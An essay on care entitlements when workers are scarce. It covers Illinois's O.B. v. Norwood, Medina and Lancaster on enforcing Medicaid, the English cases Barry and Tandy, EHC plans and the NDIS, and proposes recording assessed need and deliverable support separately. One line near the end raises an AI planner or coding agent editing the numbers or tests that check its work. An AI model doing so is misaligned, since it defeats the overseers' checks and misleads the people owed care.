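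Sen's answer is a good defence of keeping the larger figure, but it is less useful to a woman who wants somebody to act, since an official could consider her case seriously and still do nothing. In *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties*, Elizabeth Ashford makes the stronger claim that such rights are genuine before the right institutions exist, and that they make reforming the existing ones a matter of justice. Her argument still leaves a problem that the political theorist David Miller raises, which is that when there isn't enough for everyone, people's rights seem to conflict and somebody has to ration.

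These philosophers were mostly writing about global poverty, where it is hard to say who should act. A disability scheme in a rich country has an agency with money, staff and legal powers, so it is much easier to identify who has the duty to act.

### O.B.'s nurses

American judges have had to decide how far an entitlement binds a government. FindLaw's *O.B. v. Norwood* gives the text of a 2016 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit about a two-year-old who breathed with a ventilator and could not digest food normally. While O.B. was in hospital as a baby, Illinois's Medicaid agency approved up to 18 hours a day of home nursing, with a budget of just under $20,000 a month, but left the parents to find the nurses. That took almost a year, and O.B. stayed in hospital throughout.

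The hospital cost the state about $78,000 a month, so the lack of nurses added more than $58,000 a month to the state's costs. Other families were affected too. The National Health Law Program, which helped to represent the plaintiffs, says that more than 1,200 children in Illinois had approval for nursing at home.

Illinois argued that Medicaid obliged it to pay for care but not to produce any. Before 2010 the law's wording supported that argument, because the Medicaid Act defined "medical assistance" as payment of some or all of the cost of care. In 2003 the same court had called Medicaid a payment scheme. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act widened the definition to include both payment and the care itself. Illinois replied that the new wording let it choose between paying for care and providing it. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the court, rejected this because other parts of the Act require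 states to arrange the treatment that a child's check-ups show to be necessary, and to furnish assistance "with reasonable promptness".

The court upheld a preliminary order, pending a trial, that Illinois take "immediate and affirmative steps" to arrange the nursing. It did not order the state to deliver 18 hours a day. Posner accepted that a judge could not take nurses away from other patients, or make the state pay nurses more. Judge Frank Easterbrook agreed with the result but stressed that, if there really was a shortage, O.B. could get the full hours only if other people who deserved care got less. He thought the agency would comply by working through the options it had already listed for the trial judge, and that nobody should punish it for trying one that failed.

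Illinois said it was short of nurses, but it gave the appeals court no evidence of this and could not identify a single nurse it had recruited for these children. If the shortage was real, an agency that had kept an estimate of supply and a record of what it had tried would have had a much better defence.

### Who can still sue

Suits like this one usually depend on section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state officials who violate their rights. In June 2025 the Supreme Court made that law much harder to use. It ruled six to three (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2025) in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* that patients cannot use section 1983 to enforce a Medicaid rule about choosing a provider.

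In *Lancaster v. Cartmell*, a Tenth Circuit appeals court ruling, Tymkovich (2025) explains that Medicaid offers states money on conditions, and that when a state breaks a condition, the usual remedy is for the federal government to stop the money. An individual can sue only if Congress has created a right for people like them in clear and unambiguous language. Words such as "must" and "shall" are not enough.

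Tymkovich then applied this test to the "reasonable promptness" provision and held that individuals cannot enforce it through section 1983. The plaintiffs were a couple who had moved about $3.8 million of property to a company owned by their children, and the case did not involve nurses. But the ruling applies to the provision itself, so a family in O.B.'s position in that circuit cannot enforce it through section 1983 either.

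Other circuits have yet to decide, but enforcement looks doubtful. Vasser (2026), in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*, finds that every appeals court to consider the provision before *Medina* had held it at least partly enforceable, but doubts that those rulings will survive. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports that a federal court in Virginia has since dismissed a suit that relied on the provision.

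Children may still be able to sue, because O.B.'s case also rested on Medicaid's special provisions for treating people under 21. Bazelon Center's *Plaintiffs’ Sur-Reply in Further Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Partial Judgment* (2026), a brief for children suing the District of Columbia, argues that these provisions pass the new test because they leave states no discretion to refuse necessary treatment and concern only what the child needs. The brief adds that no court has found them unenforceable. The Attorney General of Hawaii (2025), defending against a similar claim, argues that the provisions lack the required wording.

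*Medina* did not change the 2010 definition, so states still have to provide care as well as pay for it. It is unclear whether a person who goes without care can make the state provide it. If not, enforcement falls to federal officials, whose main tool is withholding money from the programme that the person depends on.

### Barry, Tandy and the size of a need

English courts have considered whether a council short of resources may take the earlier step of lowering its assessment of what someone needs. The House of Lords, then the highest court, gave different answers in two cases little more than a year apart.

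In *ex parte Barry* (1997), Gloucestershire had stopped providing cleaning and laundry for a disabled 79-year-old man after central government cut its funding. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that a council could consider its resources when it assessed need under a 1970 disability law. The majority thought that "need" has no meaning without some standard, and that nobody can sensibly set that standard without considering cost. However, once the council accepted that it had to meet a need, it could not refuse for lack of money. Lord Lloyd, who dissented, observed that a child who needs new shoes still needs them even if the parents cannot afford them.

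*Ex parte Tandy* (1998) concerned Beth Tandy, who was too ill to attend school. East Sussex cut her home tuition from five hours a week to three to save money. The Lords ruled unanimously that the council had to decide on educational grounds alone what education was suitable, though it could then choose the cheaper of two suitable arrangements. The judges distinguished *Barry* because the wording of the education law set a more objective standard.

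*Tandy* is the better model for a planner. Under *Barry*, a council can lower its assessment of need to fit what it can supply, and anyone who later compares needs with services will find that they match. Both cases were about money, which a council can move from roads to tutors, but moving money doesn't help if there are no tutors to hire. Even then, the shortage doesn't change what education would suit a sick child, although it changes what she receives.

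National eligibility rules under the Care Act 2014 have since replaced councils' own thresholds for adults' care, so *Barry* now matters less there.

### A duty to deliver, without a count of deliveries

England goes furthest with education, health and care plans, which are for children and young people up to 25 who need more help than a school can ordinarily give. Under the Children and Families Act 2014, the council must secure the special educational provision in the plan, and the local health body must arrange the health care. A council that fails to secure the educational provision cannot defend itself by showing that it tried its best. If a plan specifies an hour of speech therapy a week and no therapist comes, the family can complain to an ombudsman or ask the High Court to order the council to provide it.

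The law requires the support in a plan to be delivered, but Department for Education statistics do not count how many of the therapy hours in plans took place. The headline figure measures how quickly councils issue plans. In 2024, they issued 46% of new plans within the legal limit of 20 weeks. About 639,000 people had a plan in January 2025.

An absolute duty also gives a council a reason to write a vague plan. A breach of "access to speech therapy as required" is hard to prove, so the courts have insisted that plans should normally state how much provision a child will get.

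In May 2020, when the pandemic made much of this provision impossible, the government let councils meet their duty by using "reasonable endeavours" for three months. Councils did not have to rewrite the plans, so the record of what each child needed stayed unchanged. The full duty returned in August.

### What an NDIS participant can claim

The NDIS is closer to the scheme Illinois would have preferred. The agency must pay for approved support once somebody has provided it. Under its founding Act, the agency "may" fund organisations and help people with coordination and referral, so it has the power to bring a therapist to a town but no duty to any particular resident to do so.

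A participant who cannot find a therapist can try workarounds such as video appointments, complain to the agency, or challenge an assessment that missed a need. They cannot require the agency to find them a therapist, and they generally cannot spend stated therapy money on other help. A shortage does not entitle them to an early reassessment, but a significant and lasting loss of ability can. A man whose speech gets worse because no therapist came may therefore qualify for a new plan with more therapy, which he would still be unable to buy.

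### Two numbers and a name

Much of the disagreement comes from making one number do two jobs. The entitlement has to describe what a person should have and also predict what they will get, and in a thin market no single figure can do both. A scheme could record the two separately. For a resident of the remote district, the record might be:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assessed need | 10 hours a week |
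| Deliverable support | About 5 hours a week, and 3 in a bad week |
| Evidence | Both local providers contacted on 1 December; neither has more hours |
| Difference | 5 hours a week |
| Reason | Too few workers |
| Who must act | Regional commissioning manager, who has money for a visiting team |
| Next step | Obtain quotes by 15 January |

An official would tell the woman that she needs 10 hours but should plan on 5 for now, and on only 3 for anything she cannot do without. She could then decide whether to leave her parents' home. Her budget would still cover 10 hours, so she could buy more as soon as they became available.

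The remaining risk is that ten people book all the hours. To prevent this, the scheme could reserve 5 hours a week for each resident until, say, the Wednesday before, and then let anyone book what is left. This would share the hours as fairly as a cut would, without changing anyone's entitlement.

Who must act depends on why the hours are not being supplied. If there are too few workers, someone who can commission more should act. If the woman cannot work out how to use her plan, a support coordinator should help her, and if the government has not released the money, the minister must act. *O.B.* suggests that the person responsible should have to take specific steps by set dates and report what happened. An ombudsman or court could check this without knowing how to recruit a nurse. A duty to supply all 10 hours at once would put the manager in breach on the first day, while a duty merely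 to consider the problem would be too easy to satisfy.

An AI planner would schedule support using the second number and report the shortfall against the first. It should be able to read both numbers but change neither, for the same reason that a coding agent should not be able to edit the tests that check its code.

### How the two numbers could go wrong

The lower number may become the normal one. Two Australian programmes already come close to this design, though in both the two numbers differ because of money, not supply. NDIS plans like Andie's show totals from before and after the October cuts, and by early 2026 people usually started Support at Home on the interim 60%. It would help if the lower number lapsed after six months unless an official renewed it with fresh evidence, but busy officials could end up renewing it out of habit.

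Officials would also be under pressure to reduce the number of hours assessed as needed. The woman's shortfall falls from 5 hours to 2 if providers deliver 8 hours, or if an assessor decides she needs only 7. Either would satisfy a manager who has to answer for the shortfall. The scheme should therefore publish the hours needed and the hours delivered, not just the difference, and have outsiders repeat a sample of the assessments. The NDIS's new assessors will be agency employees, which makes that check more important.

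Estimates of supply can be self-fulfilling. A woman who is told that 5 hours is all she can expect may not ring a third provider. She will then receive 5 hours, and the estimate will look accurate. To test its estimates, the scheme could pick some people at random and have a coordinator keep searching for their full 10 hours. If the search regularly finds 7, the estimates are too low.

Naming a responsible person achieves nothing unless that person has the money and authority to act, and it could make things worse by giving everyone else somebody to blame. A manager who has the money may close the gap by hiring carers away from aged care, which is Easterbrook's worry about the nurses. Detecting this requires recording the same two numbers for aged care.
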